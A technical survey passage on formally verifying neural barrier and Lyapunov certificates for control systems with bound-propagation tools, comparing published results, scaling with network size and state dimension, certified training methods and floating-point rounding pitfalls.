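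A Hamilton-Jacobi residual contains only first derivatives, which makes it easier to bound, but other differences make it harder. Air3D has four inputs, while the four equations have only two, position and time. The Hamiltonian H also adds absolute values, and DeepReach's sine layers are much wider than the layers in the table.

For general equations, ∂-CROWN does not guarantee that a small residual means a small error in the solution. The theorem by Solanki and colleagues guarantees this for reachability, so ∂-CROWN-style bounds could replace dReal in their method.

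### How close the published proofs come

Nobody appears to have published such a combination, or any other bound-propagation proof for a learned reachability value function that includes time and a disturbance. Vertovec and colleagues list certificates for reachability as future work. *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* shows that DeepReach's method can converge uniformly to the true solution, but this doesn't bound the error of a particular trained network. It also describes earlier methods that correct a learned set after training, but their guarantees hold only with high probability.

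The closest result with α,β-CROWN is for functions that do not depend on time. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (Liu, 2026) considers Lyapunov functions and the optimal cost of steering a system to an equilibrium, without a disturbance. If the residual at each state x is at most a fraction ε of the running cost Q(x), the learned cost is within a fraction ε of the true one. For ε = 0.1, the controller derived from the network costs at most 22% more than the optimum. The residual has to shrink to zero at the equilibrium because the time horizon is infinite, so even a tiny constant error could add up without limit. Over a finite period from t to T, an error of at most ε₂ adds up to at most ε₂(T − t).

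Yang, Hu and colleagues verified learned discrete-time value functions for all nine tasks of the cersyve benchmark in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024). They consider it almost impossible to verify the reachability equation itself because of approximation errors, so they prove only that the set V ≤ 0, which is the safe side in their convention, is invariant and contains no failure states. The controller is fixed, there is no disturbance, and the discrete-time condition doesn't involve the gradient. The proof uses mixed-integer linear programming, which is exact for piecewise-linear functions, and CROWN only supplies the pre-activation ranges.

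## How large are the networks and systems certified so far?

For barriers and Lyapunov functions that depend only on the state, the main published experiments with bound propagation include complete continuous-time proofs for systems with up to four state variables and for networks with up to 512 hidden neurons, but no single proof reaches both sizes. For systems with six state variables, the results are a proof that one level set is invariant and several partial proofs along barrier boundaries.

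In the table below, "all" means the verifier settled every box. A percentage is the share of boxes along the barrier's boundary where the verifier proved the condition, for the best setting with the study's standard network. "Interval product" is the 2024 method by Wang, Knoedler and colleagues.

| Study | System | State variables | Hidden layers | Proved | Time (s) | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
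| Li and colleagues | Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | not stated | all | 3.94 | dReal: 39,265 s |
| Li and colleagues | Double integrator | 2 | not stated | all | 3.00 | dReal: 359 s |
| Li and colleagues | Pendulum, large torque | 2 | not stated | all | 3.64 | dReal: 1,480 s |
| Li and colleagues | Pendulum, small torque | 2 | not stated | all | 3.94 | dReal: 1,709 s |
| Li and colleagues | Path tracking, large input | 2 | not stated | all | 3.77 | dReal: 114 s |
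| Li and colleagues | Path tracking, small input | 2 | not stated | all | 3.67 | dReal: 142 s |
| Li and colleagues | Cart-pole | 4 | not stated | all | 76,443 | dReal: no answer |
| Li and colleagues | Planar quadrotor | 6 | not stated | one level set invariant | 209,504 | none |
| Vertovec and colleagues | Barrier 2 | 2 | 64, 64 | all | 1.66 | dReal: 635 s |
| Vertovec and colleagues | Barrier 3 | 2 | 64, 64 | all | 5.83 | dReal: 1,820 s |
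| Vertovec and colleagues | Barrier 4 | 3 | 64, 64 | all | 25.4 | dReal: timeout |
| Vertovec and colleagues | Darboux | 2 | 128, 256, 128 | all | 145 | dReal: timeout |
| Vertovec and colleagues | 2D control | 2 | 64, 64, 8 | all | 5.86 | none |
| Vertovec and colleagues | Cart-pole | 4 | 64, 64 | all | 2,147 | none |
| Hu and colleagues | Dubins car | 3 | 16, 64, 16 | 77.8% | – | interval product: 75.0% |
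| Hu and colleagues | Point robot | 4 | 16, 64, 16 | 40.4% | – | interval product: 39.1% |
| Hu and colleagues | Planar quadrotor | 6 | 16, 64, 16 | 47.5% | – | interval product: 31.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues (LightCROWN) | Pendulum | 2 | 6 | 99.3% | 27 | interval product: 99.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues (LightCROWN) | Dubins car | 3 | 64 | 90.5% | 80 | interval product: 75.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues (LightCROWN) | Planar quadrotor | 6 | 8 | 92.8% | 903 | interval product: 42.1% |

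### Speed compared with dReal

Li and colleagues timed their extended α,β-CROWN against the SMT solver dReal on the six problems with two state variables. Dividing one time by the other gives these speed-ups:

| Problem | Speed-up over dReal |
|---|---|
| Path tracking, large input | 30 |
| Path tracking, small input | 39 |
| Double integrator | 120 |
| Pendulum, large torque | 406 |
| Pendulum, small torque | 434 |
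| Van der Pol oscillator | 9,966 |

The paper's text gives the range of speed-ups as 40 to 10,000, but both path-tracking problems have speed-ups below 40. The upper figure comes from a single problem, and the next-largest speed-up is less than a twentieth of it.

Nearly all the variation in these ratios comes from dReal. Its slowest run took 345 times as long as its fastest, while α,β-CROWN took between 3.0 and 3.9 seconds every time. Such uniform times suggest that α,β-CROWN spends much of each run on loading and setup. If so, these problems are too easy to show how fast its bounding is, and the ratios mostly reflect how hard each problem is for dReal.

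Vertovec and colleagues ran dReal and their own method on identical networks. Their method was 383 times as fast on Barrier 2, whose dynamics contain an exponential and a squared sine, and 312 times as fast on Barrier 3, which has two obstacles to avoid. dReal timed out on Darboux and on Barrier 4, in which a small aircraft steers around an obstacle. If all four problems had the same time limit, it was longer than the 1,820 seconds dReal took on Barrier 3, so their method was at least 72 times as fast on Barrier 4 and at least 12 times as fast on Darboux, which has the largest network.

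The hardware accounts for part of the advantage. dReal searches on an ordinary processor, while both bound-propagation methods handle many regions at once on a graphics processor. An engineer who wants a proof still benefits, but the ratios don't isolate the effect of replacing exact reasoning with linear bounds. Vertovec and colleagues used a modest desktop computer with an Intel i7-6700K processor and a GTX 1060, a consumer graphics card from 2016. Li and colleagues don't report their hardware or the sizes of their networks.

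### From two state variables to six

The times rise sharply with the number of state variables. For the cart-pole, Li and colleagues needed 76,443 seconds (about 21 hours), roughly 20,000 times as long as for their two-variable problems. dReal returned no answer for the cart-pole. Still, when they trained the certificate and controller five times from different random starts, their verifier proved the condition each time. In the example they describe in detail, the excluded neighbourhood of the equilibrium fills 0.003% of the certified region.

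The result for the planar quadrotor is much weaker. It took 209,504 seconds (58 hours) to compute and shows only that trajectories starting in the set V ≤ 0.2 stay in that set.

The claims for the larger systems in the same study rest on testing. For the quadrotor's full region of attraction, and for two other six-variable aircraft models, a gradient-based search found no counterexample. For a three-dimensional quadrotor with twelve state variables, Li and colleagues simulated over a million trajectories, all of which converged. But longer searches with more starting points often found states where the Lyapunov condition fails. In those cases the learned function does not certify the controller, though the controller may work well.

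Vertovec and colleagues also certified a cart-pole, in 2,147 seconds, or 36 minutes. That is a 36th of the time that Li and colleagues needed, but the two proofs have little in common apart from the name of the system:

- The box that Li and colleagues had to cover has about 400 times the volume, mainly because it allows much higher speeds.
- Their certificate is a Lyapunov function, whose margin becomes very small near the equilibrium. Vertovec and colleagues proved a barrier condition, with a safe set that limits only the cart's position.
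- Li and colleagues fixed a neural controller and had to bound it too. Vertovec and colleagues needed only to show that some force between −10 and 10 newtons satisfies the condition at each state.

The factor of 36 is therefore not evidence that either verifier is faster. Comparing their speeds would require running both on the same certificate and machine.

### Partial proofs along a boundary

Hu et al. and Zhang et al. report the percentage of a barrier's boundary they can prove with a limited number of splits. These rates are useful for comparing bounding methods, but a barrier is certified only when its whole boundary is proved, and no rate in either paper's tables reaches 100%. The highest is 99.3%, for a pendulum barrier with six neurons on a grid of 600 by 600 boxes.

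A barrier can be valid even if its rate is low. In a 2024 experiment on the Dubins car with α = 0.1 and ordinary training, Hu and colleagues removed the limit on splitting and continued until they had proved every box. With the limit, their standard network had scored 70.0% in this setting, so the missing 30% probably reflects unfinished splitting rather than violations. In the same experiment, their method, which gives tighter bounds, finished sooner than the interval product on the small networks but not always on the largest, because interval arithmetic needs less computation per box.

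LightCROWN's result for the planar quadrotor looks like the strongest with six state variables, at 92.8% against 42.1% for the interval product. It took 903 seconds on a Xeon server processor, while the interval product took 1,502. But the network has only eight hidden neurons, and the score is for α = 0. At α = 0.5 it falls to 44.7%. α matters only at states off the boundary, and the boxes are large enough to contain many of these. The grid has six divisions per axis, so each box spans a sixth of each variable's range. This makes 46,656 boxes, of which the verifier keeps those that appear to contain part of the boundary. Matching the pendulum's 600 divisions per axis would take about 5 × 10¹⁶ boxes.

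With ordinary training, LightCROWN proved 71.2% of the quadrotor's boxes at α = 0, and the other two methods that Zhang and colleagues compared proved 48.8%. At both α = 0.1 and α = 0.2, all three proved 13.2%. Since the methods bound the gradient differently, their identical results suggest that the gradient bounds are probably not the limit there. The condition may fail in the remaining boxes, possibly only in the parts where h is on the unsafe side, where a barrier doesn't have to satisfy it.

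The interval product appears as a baseline in both studies, which gives a rough idea of how far their scores can be compared. These are its scores for barriers with ordinary training:

| System and α | In the tests by Hu and colleagues | In the tests by Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dubins car, α = 0.1 | 61.7% | 50.7% |
| Dubins car, α = 0.5 | 49.2% | 42.8% |
| Planar quadrotor, α = 0.1 | 31.4% | 13.2% |
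| Planar quadrotor, α = 0.5 | 31.9% | 13.0% |

The two studies' scores for the same method on systems with the same names differ by up to 19 percentage points. The studies used different grids and different networks (ReLU with three hidden layers in one, tanh with a single layer in the other). Comparing verifiers within one study is informative, but a gap this large between studies may have nothing to do with the verifiers.

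### Network size and state dimension

Four of Vertovec and colleagues' test problems have networks with the same hidden layers but different numbers of state variables, while Darboux has a much larger network and only two state variables. Dividing the total time by the number of regions examined roughly separates the effect of network size from that of the number of state variables.

| Problem | State variables | Weights in the network | Regions | Time per region (ms) |
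|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier 2 | 2 | 4,288 | 1,432 | 1.2 |
| Barrier 3 | 2 | 4,288 | 3,554 | 1.6 |
| Barrier 4 | 3 | 4,352 | 25,446 | 1.0 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 4,416 | 3,026,098 | 0.7 |
| Darboux | 2 | 65,920 | 9,142 | 15.8 |

In the first four rows, the number of regions grows from a few thousand to three million, while the time per region stays close to a millisecond. The time per region is lowest for the cart-pole, perhaps because a long list of regions keeps the graphics processor fully occupied. Darboux has 15 times as many weights as Barrier 2 and takes 14 times as long per region, but it needs only 2.6 to 6.4 times as many regions as the other two problems in the table with two state variables.

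The larger network increased total proof time by a factor of 25 to 87, while two more state variables increased it by a factor of about 370 to 1,300. The dynamics also change from row to row, and the cart-pole has the most complicated equations, so this isn't a controlled experiment. The 2D control problem has two free inputs and took only 5.86 seconds, which suggests that free inputs are not the main reason for the cart-pole's long run.

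If going from four state variables to six multiplied the number of regions by the same factor as going from two to four did, the proof would need between 2.6 and 6.4 billion regions. Checking them at 0.7 milliseconds each would take three to eight weeks on the same graphics card. The estimate is crude, but it suggests why nobody in these studies has completed such a proof. A newer card would be considerably faster, and the regions can be divided among several cards, but the number of regions would still grow just as fast with dimension.

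Vertovec and colleagues conclude that their method scales to much larger networks than SMT solvers do. The Darboux result supports this, because the SMT solver dReal timed out there. But dReal also timed out on Barrier 4, whose network is no larger than ones it had handled, so the number of state variables evidently limits it too. Timing both tools on one system with several network sizes would test the conclusion better.

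Hu and colleagues did vary the network on one system, the Dubins car. These are the shares of boundary boxes that their method proved at α = 0.1:

| Hidden layers | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8 | 55.8% | 78.8% |
| 16, 64, 16 | 70.0% | 77.8% |
| 64, 128, 64 | 75.2% | 48.1% |

A larger network helps in one column and hurts in the other. Hu and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects. A larger network is harder to bound, but it can also be a better barrier, so more can be proved about it. With adversarial training, the small network is already a good barrier, so the extra neurons only make verification harder. The score alone can't separate these effects because each network size gives a different barrier.

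Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on a single tanh layer of 8 to 128 neurons. With 128 neurons and α = 0.5, LightCROWN verified 78% of the boxes, against 53% for both other methods, with little difference in running time. Better derivative ranges can therefore matter more as a layer gets wider, though the test doesn't cover deeper networks.

### Enumerating the pieces of a ReLU network

ReLU networks also allow exact verification. The surfaces where neurons switch on or off divide the state space into pieces, and on each piece the network is linear, so its gradient is a constant vector p. A verifier that lists the pieces can use p directly instead of bounding the gradient. It has to show that p·f(x) ≥ 0 on the part of the boundary h = 0 inside each piece, and it needs a further check where pieces meet. Hongchao Zhang and others published an exact verifier for ReLU barriers in 2023.

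The difficulty is the number of pieces. A single hidden layer of N neurons divides an n-dimensional space into at most

1 + N + C(N, 2) + … + C(N, n)

pieces, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons out of N.

| Hidden neurons | 2 state variables | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37 | 93 | 163 | 247 |
| 64 | 2,081 | 43,745 | 679,121 | 83 million |

Only pieces that the boundary crosses matter, so the real number is usually smaller. Additional layers can cut the pieces up further.

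For a very small network, enumeration can be the better choice even with six state variables. A ReLU network as small as LightCROWN's quadrotor barrier would have at most 247 pieces, far fewer than the 46,656 boxes in the grid. Bound propagation becomes the better choice when layers are wide. Doubling the width of a large layer multiplies the maximum number of pieces by about 2ⁿ for n state variables, or 64 for six. Doubling the width of every layer makes the weight matrices up to four times as large, and the time bound propagation takes per box grows roughly in proportion if the Darboux result is typical.

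Even with an exact gradient, the verifier must still minimise p·f(x) over the part of the boundary in each piece. If f is linear, this is a linear program, which a computer solves quickly. If f contains sines or products of state variables, the problem is nonlinear and may again require bounds and splitting.

None of these studies reports run times for both enumeration and gradient bounds on the same network. Vertovec and colleagues report a larger invariant set for Darboux than the 2023 work found, which they attribute to their large tanh network. That is a reason to want to be able to verify such networks, but it doesn't show that verifying them takes less time.

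### Forward-invariant sets without a gradient

Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, use α,β-CROWN to cover many more systems. They take a finished neural controller and search for a set of states that the controlled system can't leave. They found such a set for all 45 of their test systems. A baseline they adapted from a method for a related problem found none and was much slower on 40 of the 45.

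However, α,β-CROWN doesn't bound a derivative in these proofs. Song and colleagues treat the controller and the machine it controls as a single function, which takes the current state and returns the state one sensing period later. The verifier has to prove that this function maps a box of states into itself, which requires 2n inequalities on the function's outputs for n state variables.

Invariant sets are seldom boxes, so Song and colleagues first train an invertible neural network that maps the state to new coordinates. They fix a box in these coordinates and adjust the network until trajectories appear to stay inside it. After the proof, the inverse network maps the box back to a curved set of ordinary states. The verifier never multiplies a gradient by the dynamics, so the 45 proofs belong with the discrete-time results and are not evidence of how large a system gradient bounds can certify.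 They may still be a practical alternative for a digital controller that acts at fixed intervals, although α,β-CROWN checks the inequality only for the state at the end of each interval, not for the motion in between.

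## Can training make the condition easier to certify?

Proof time depends partly on which network training produces. Two networks can satisfy the derivative condition equally well, yet the proof for one may need a thousand times as many boxes as the proof for the other. Several research groups have therefore changed training to produce certificates that a verifier can check in practice.

### True but hard to prove

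The simplest obstacle is a small margin, since the bounds on q then have to be more accurate and the boxes smaller.

Large weights are an obstacle even when the margin is comfortable. Consider the network

w·tanh(x + 1/w) − w·tanh(x),

which has two neurons with outgoing weights w and −w. For any large w it is close to tanh′(x), and the versions with w = 10 and w = 100 never differ by more than 0.04. These are their bounds on [−0.5, 0.5]:

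| w | True range | Linear bound propagation (CROWN's lines) | Interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | [0.75, 1.00] | [0.56, 1.20] | [−8.4, 10.0] |
| 100 | [0.78, 1.00] | [−1.07, 2.85] | [−91.6, 93.2] |

The two large contributions nearly cancel in the network's output, but the errors from bounding each tanh with lines do not cancel, and w multiplies them. If a condition required the output to be at least 0.5, the verifier could prove it for w = 10 by computing bounds once. For w = 100 it would have to split the box, even though that network's true minimum is slightly higher than the minimum for w = 10.

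Strong curvature comes from large incoming weights. In tanh(kx), the factor k has the same effect as the frequency factor of a sine network, so doubling k requires boxes half as wide.

Training on sampled states does little to make the network's gradient easier to bound. The loss depends only on the network's values and slopes at those states, so it can be low even when the gradient is very hard to bound.

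### Adding counterexamples to the data

The usual way to train a certificate is counterexample-guided training, which control researchers call CEGIS (counterexample-guided inductive synthesis). Vertovec and colleagues trace many of the training methods for neural barriers back to it. It alternates between learning and searching:

1. Train the network on sampled states.
2. Search for states where the condition fails, using an SMT solver, an integer-programming solver or gradient descent on q.
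3. Add those states to the data and train again.
4. When the search finds nothing more, run the verifier.

Training on counterexamples removes violations, but it does little to make the network easier to bound. In the Lyapunov method that Li and colleagues published in 2025, the loss at a counterexample is max(0, V̇), which is zero as soon as V̇ stops being positive, so a repaired state may end up with almost no margin. Li and colleagues also found that without a good starting point, training can't eliminate counterexamples as fast as they accumulate.

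Their remedy is a first stage that trains the controller and the Lyapunov function together before any counterexample search. It uses a theorem by Vladimir Zubov, which describes the exact region of attraction through a function W that is 0 at the equilibrium and rises to 1 at the region's edge. In the version that Li and colleagues use, with the equilibrium at the origin, W satisfies

∇W·f = −a(1 + W)(1 − W)‖x‖ᵖ,

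where a and p are positive constants. The right-hand side prescribes how fast W has to fall, so training on this equation aims for a definite margin. The margin vanishes only at the equilibrium and at the edge of the region.

The first stage samples training states both inside the current estimate of the region and far outside it. On the cart-pole, the final region fills less than 1% of the training box, so almost all random samples from the box would fall outside the region. The first stage also simulates trajectories from inside the estimate and enlarges the box to contain those that converge. The second stage uses counterexample-guided training, with a penalty that keeps the level sets from moving much.

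To test the design, Li and colleagues trained three reduced versions of it on the cart-pole. They reported success rates under three checks: a formal proof, a gradient-based search that finds no counterexample, and simulated trajectories that all converge.

| Training on the cart-pole | Formal proof | No counterexample found | Trajectories converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full two-stage method | 100% | 100% | 100% |
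| Both stages, random sampling | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First stage only | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Counterexample stage only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The contrast is as large as possible, though Li and colleagues describe only five training runs per method. The reduced versions failed because the condition was false. The search found real counterexamples in every case (middle column), so no verifier could have proved it. The ablation is therefore strong evidence about how to obtain a valid certificate for this system, but it doesn't show that the method makes a valid certificate easier to bound. The successful cart-pole proof still took about 21 hours.

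### Running the verifier during training

Wang and colleagues replaced the counterexample search with the verifier. Training pauses every 20 epochs (passes through the training data) while the verifier checks the whole state space, and the centres of all the boxes where it can't prove the condition are added to the training data. Training ends when a check leaves no unproven boxes, and that check proves the condition over the whole state space.

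Their loss is zero at an admissible state when

min{ρ(x) − h(x), q(x) − λ} = 0,

where ρ is the signed distance to the edge of the admissible set and λ is a small constant, 0.05 in their experiments. This is the reachability equation for an unlimited time horizon, with λ subtracted from the margin. A network that solved it exactly would have q ≥ λ at every admissible state, so λ gives the verifier some room.

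On an inverted pendulum, a barrier with 36 neurons still violated the condition after 200 epochs on fixed data. The same network passed after another 40 epochs with the verifier in the loop. The whole run took 1,214 seconds. A version that used an SMT solver to find counterexamples was still failing when it reached its iteration limit after 5,312 seconds.

Each round of verification took about 15 seconds with either tool, but the time per counterexample was 0.004 seconds for the bounds and 1.34 seconds for the solver. One round therefore yields roughly 4,000 new training states with the bounds, compared with 11 with the solver. But where a box failed only because its bound was loose, the condition may already hold at the centre, leaving no violation there for training to correct. The method uses the bounds to choose training states but doesn't include them in the loss.

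### Training on the bound itself

Certified training includes the certified bounds in the loss. Linear bound propagation computes a bound from the network's weights using matrix multiplications and other differentiable operations, so gradient descent can improve the bound directly. For the two-neuron network above, a loss that included the certified lower bound would push w down from 100 towards 10, while a loss on sampled values would be almost the same at both values of w.

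Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, apply this to Lyapunov functions with a method called CT-BaB. Bounds over the full region would be too loose to learn from, so the training data are boxes that together cover the region:

1. Divide the region into a coarse grid, with tens of thousands of boxes in most of the experiments.
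2. For each box, compute a certified upper bound on the violation of the Lyapunov condition.
3. Update the controller and the Lyapunov function to reduce the positive bounds, with a small extra penalty on the worst violation that gradient search finds.
4. After each epoch, split every unproved box in two along the variable that gives the lowest loss for the halves, and put both halves into the data.
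5. After training, run α,β-CROWN with further splitting for the final proof.

The final run can start from the boxes made during training. The table compares CT-BaB with the counterexample-guided method of Yang and colleagues. In the two output-feedback problems, the controller receives only sensor readings, and the errors in its state estimate count as extra state variables.

| System (state variables) | Proof time, counterexample training | CT-BaB, from one box | CT-BaB, from the training boxes | Increase in certified region |
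|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque (2) | 33 s | 12.4 s | 1.8 s | 2.1× |
| Pendulum, small torque (2) | 25 s | 12.0 s | 2.2 s | 2.4× |
| Path tracking, large input (2) | 39 s | 19.2 s | 3.0 s | 1.1× |
| Path tracking, small input (2) | 34 s | 17.2 s | 3.6 s | 1.3× |
| Pendulum, output feedback (4) | 94 s | 48.8 s | 5.3 s | 2.0× |
| Planar quadrotor (6) | 1.1 h | 144 s | 49 s | 16.5× |
| Quadrotor, output feedback (8) | 8.9 h | over 12 h | 0.8 h | 164× |

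The paper's headline result is the last row, where verification is 11 times as fast. That speed-up depends on reusing the training boxes. From a single box, the proof had not finished after 12 hours, although it also had a far larger region to cover. The six-variable quadrotor is better evidence that the trained functions are themselves easier to bound, because its proof was about 27 times as fast even without the training boxes. (The 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues gives a more modest factor of 5 for a planar quadrotor.)

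Splitting was still necessary after training. For the six-variable quadrotor, training ended with 29 million boxes. Of these, 95.6% passed without further work, and α,β-CROWN examined another 154 million to resolve the rest. For the eight-variable problem, α,β-CROWN examined 2.7 billion.

For the quadrotors and the cart-pole, the Lyapunov function is also quadratic, with trainable coefficients. Only the controller and any state estimator are neural networks, with eight neurons per hidden layer. The largest gains therefore come from problems where the Lyapunov function is not a neural network.

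### Adding the gradient

All these systems are discrete-time, so CT-BaB never bounds a gradient. A continuous-time version would have to add the gradient nodes to the computation graph, relax the products of gradient and dynamics, and differentiate the resulting bound with respect to the weights, for millions of boxes at every epoch. CT-BaB's neural Lyapunov functions use a variant of ReLU and absolute values, so a smooth network would be the natural replacement. Training this way might also help because the gap in a McCormick relaxation grows with the range of the gradient over a box, so the loss would penalise curvature directly.

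Other forms of certified training exist for continuous time. Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (*FI-ODE*, 2022) trained controllers with certified forward-invariant sets, and Harapanahalli and Coogan (*Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, 2024) did so for polytopic sets.

The method of Kranzlmüller and colleagues is closer, because it trains a neural barrier with gradient bounds in the loss. At every step it splits the state space to enclose the barrier's zero level in zonotopes (stretched, sheared or projected boxes). It then encloses the gradient and the dynamics on each zonotope, multiplies these enclosures to bound the Lie derivative, and adds a penalty wherever the bound has the wrong sign. Two more loss terms cover the initial and unsafe states. When the total loss reaches zero, the bounds prove that the certificate is valid, so no separate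 verification is necessary.

On 13 test problems with two to nine state variables, this succeeded from all ten random starts, with average times between 0.5 and 19 seconds. FOSSIL, a counterexample-guided tool, was faster on four of the problems, but it succeeded in only 70% of runs on the linear system with six variables and 80% on the one with eight.

The networks are tiny, however. The largest in the tests of network design had two hidden layers of five neurons. A single linear layer, whose gradient is constant and needs no bounding, worked best for the four-variable linear system, succeeding 100% of the time. Success fell to between 40% and 90% with one hidden layer of eight neurons, depending on how finely the method enclosed the zero level, and to between 30% and 50% with two hidden layers. A larger network can represent everything the linear layer can, so the failures come from the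 training and its bounds.

### Slower training, and possibly smaller regions

CT-BaB trained the six-variable quadrotor in 1.5 hours, compared with 8 minutes for counterexample-guided training. The extra training time exceeded the time saved in verification, so the total rose from 1.24 to 1.51 hours. For the eight-variable problem, the total fell from 9.0 to 2.8 hours, so the overall speedup is a factor of about 3 rather than 11. On the pendulum and path tracking with full state information, CT-BaB was faster in training as well.

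The effect on the size of the certified region is harder to judge. A certified loss rewards functions that are easy to bound, and the easiest way to satisfy a Lyapunov condition is to shrink the region in which it applies. Shi and colleagues warn that the region could collapse to almost nothing, so they add a penalty that takes effect when too few random samples lie inside it. For the six-variable quadrotor, the target was 10% of the box, but the certified region they report fills only about 1%. This suggests that the penalty did not fully offset the loss's tendency to shrink the region.

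Even so, their regions were larger than those from counterexample-guided training on all seven systems in the table. Li and colleagues later ran both methods five times each, with less uniform results on the systems with two state variables:

| System | Counterexample training: region (success rate) | CT-BaB: region (success rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 1.4 (80%) | 20.2 (80%) |
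| Double integrator | 18.2 (60%) | 130.3 (60%) |
| Pendulum, large torque | 70.6 (100%) | 487.5 (80%) |
| Pendulum, small torque | 217.3 (60%) | 306.3 (40%) |
| Path tracking, large input | 24.1 (100%) | 15.3 (60%) |
| Path tracking, small input | 14.9 (100%) | 12.5 (100%) |

CT-BaB's average region is larger on four systems and smaller on the two path-tracking problems, where its results also varied widely between runs. Its success rate is no higher on any system. Certified training therefore can produce small regions, though it generally doesn't, and it may need several attempts.

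The two-stage method, which trains on counterexamples, certified larger regions than either. On the cart-pole, its regions had an average volume of 306, while CT-BaB succeeded in only one of five runs, with a volume of 0.93. The loss may not explain most of that difference, because CT-BaB worked in a fixed box with a volume of 16 and could not have certified a larger region, while the two-stage method enlarges its box during training. Applying a certified loss inside a growing box would be a fairer test.

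Wang and colleagues note that requiring a margin, by setting λ above zero, makes the safe set smaller, even when training doesn't use a certified loss. Their verified set for the pendulum was smaller than the one from a grid-based reachability solver, but larger than the one from another neural method that started from a hand-chosen safe set and had no verifier.

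## What can be wrong when the verifier reports success?

A verifier may report success because rounding errors hid a violation. It may also correctly prove an inequality that is too weak to support the claim drawn from it. Finally, a correct proof about a set of equations doesn't guarantee the safety of a machine that behaves differently from those equations.

### Rounding errors

In their tutorial, Li and colleagues state the theorem that α,β-CROWN's backward pass gives a valid lower bound if every linear relaxation is valid. The theorem applies to exact real arithmetic, but the program uses floating point, which rounds each result to a fixed number of digits. In single precision, PyTorch's default, one rounding can change a number by about one part in 17 million. Li and colleagues don't discuss rounding, and their theorem alone doesn't guarantee that the bound computed in an actual run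 is valid.

Such errors are usually far too small to matter for a margin like 0.523, but cancellation can magnify them. The two-neuron network from the previous section, w·tanh(x + 1/w) − w·tanh(x) with w = 10⁷, has a true value of 0.786 at x = 0.5. Each of the two products is about 4.6 million, and single-precision numbers of that size are 0.5 apart, so the computed output is a multiple of 0.5 and is wrong by at least 0.21.

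Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned rounding errors into wrong verdicts. Their main target was MIPVerify, a verifier that uses mixed-integer programming to prove that no small change to an image alters a ReLU network's classification. The attack has three steps:

1. Dim an image until MIPVerify can only just prove the property.
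2. Use the solver to find the altered image that comes closest to changing the classification.
3. Repeatedly nudge its pixels by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ until rounding in the running network changes the result.

The attack was tested on 64 images with five implementations of the network's convolutions, and it succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Every implementation used the same weights, but the attack worked on 32 images with a fast convolution algorithm that has larger rounding errors and on only 8 with matrix multiplication on a graphics processor.

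False proofs were harder to get from CROWN. It proved the property for 29 of the 32 original handwritten digits but for none of the dimmed versions, so its loose bounds left a margin for rounding error. To get a false proof, Jia and Rinard had to build a network with a neuron whose largest possible input is exactly zero. CROWN proved that this neuron never switches on, but rounding switched it on in all five implementations.

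In a proof of a derivative condition, the gap between the computed bound on q and its true minimum acts as a buffer against rounding error. Splitting the domain into smaller boxes shrinks this gap, and in very small boxes it may be no larger than the rounding error.

The invariance proof for the planar quadrotor covers the band of V from 0.2 to 0.2 + 10⁻⁵, which contains only about 670 single-precision numbers. If the rounding errors in V are less than half the band's width, the verifier has still checked a thinner band completely, which is enough for invariance. With larger errors, it may not have checked any band completely.

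### Making the arithmetic trustworthy

The standard remedy for rounding errors is directed rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that the true value always lies between them. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* points out that constraint solvers have long accounted for rounding errors, while few neural network verifiers do. dReal builds on interval methods from constraint solving, so the earlier speed comparisons may compare proofs that are not equally rigorous.

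Directed rounding gives an interval that contains the real-number result, but a computer that adds the same terms in another order may get a number outside it. Slides by the automotive supplier Continental (2026) give an example that amounts to adding 2⁵³, 1 and 1 in double precision. If the computer starts from 2⁵³, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 2⁵³. Adding the two ones first gives the exact answer, 2⁵³ + 2, and directed rounding in that order gives an interval containing only that number. Continental has built two verifiers intended to cover every order of operations, but in February 2026 it was still preparing the work for publication.

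This difficulty is smaller for control certificates than for image classifiers. The machine runs the controller but needs to evaluate h only if a safety filter uses it. Otherwise, h only has to satisfy its conditions as a mathematical function, and directed rounding in the verifier is enough for that. Rounding in the controller acts as a small error in the control input. For example, in the cart-pole system from the 2025 paper by Li and colleagues, the cart has mass 1 and the force is at most 30. If rounding changes the force by one part in a million, the cart's acceleration changes by at most 0.00003.

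A simpler idea is to require q to exceed a small positive margin instead of zero. Jia and Rinard warn that a guessed margin guarantees nothing, because a network can amplify rounding errors by any factor, as in the example with w = 10⁷. If the margin exceeds a calculated bound on the rounding error of the particular computation, passing the test proves that the exact value of q is positive. For a weighted sum of 64 terms in single precision, that error is at most about four millionths of the sum of the terms' absolute values. Adding up such bounds through the network and its gradient gives the required margin.

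*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) gives examples where Lipschitz-based guarantees proved over the real numbers fail when the network runs in floating point, especially in 16-bit precision. This happens even with formally verified certifiers, because their verification assumed exact arithmetic.

Another option is to have the verifier save a proof that a second program can check. The proof only needs to contain the final boxes and the slopes used on each. A short, slow program could then recompute each bound once with directed rounding, without searching or tuning. If the verifier started from a single box, the second program would process only about half of the boxes the verifier examined. This check would also catch programming errors in the verifier, which directed rounding alone does not.

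### Correct proofs of too weak a condition

A Lyapunov proof can easily leave out the boundary condition that keeps trajectories inside the box. The algorithm printed in the 2025 paper tests only whether V falls in the band between c₁ and c₂ before it returns "verified", although the paper's theorem also requires the boundary condition. The tutorial's continuous-time example omits it too, because its computation graph returns only V and V̇, and the boundary condition needs the components of f. The code that Li and colleagues used for their results may well check the faces of the box separately, but anyone who copies the printed example needs a second run to check the boundary condition before claiming a region of attraction.

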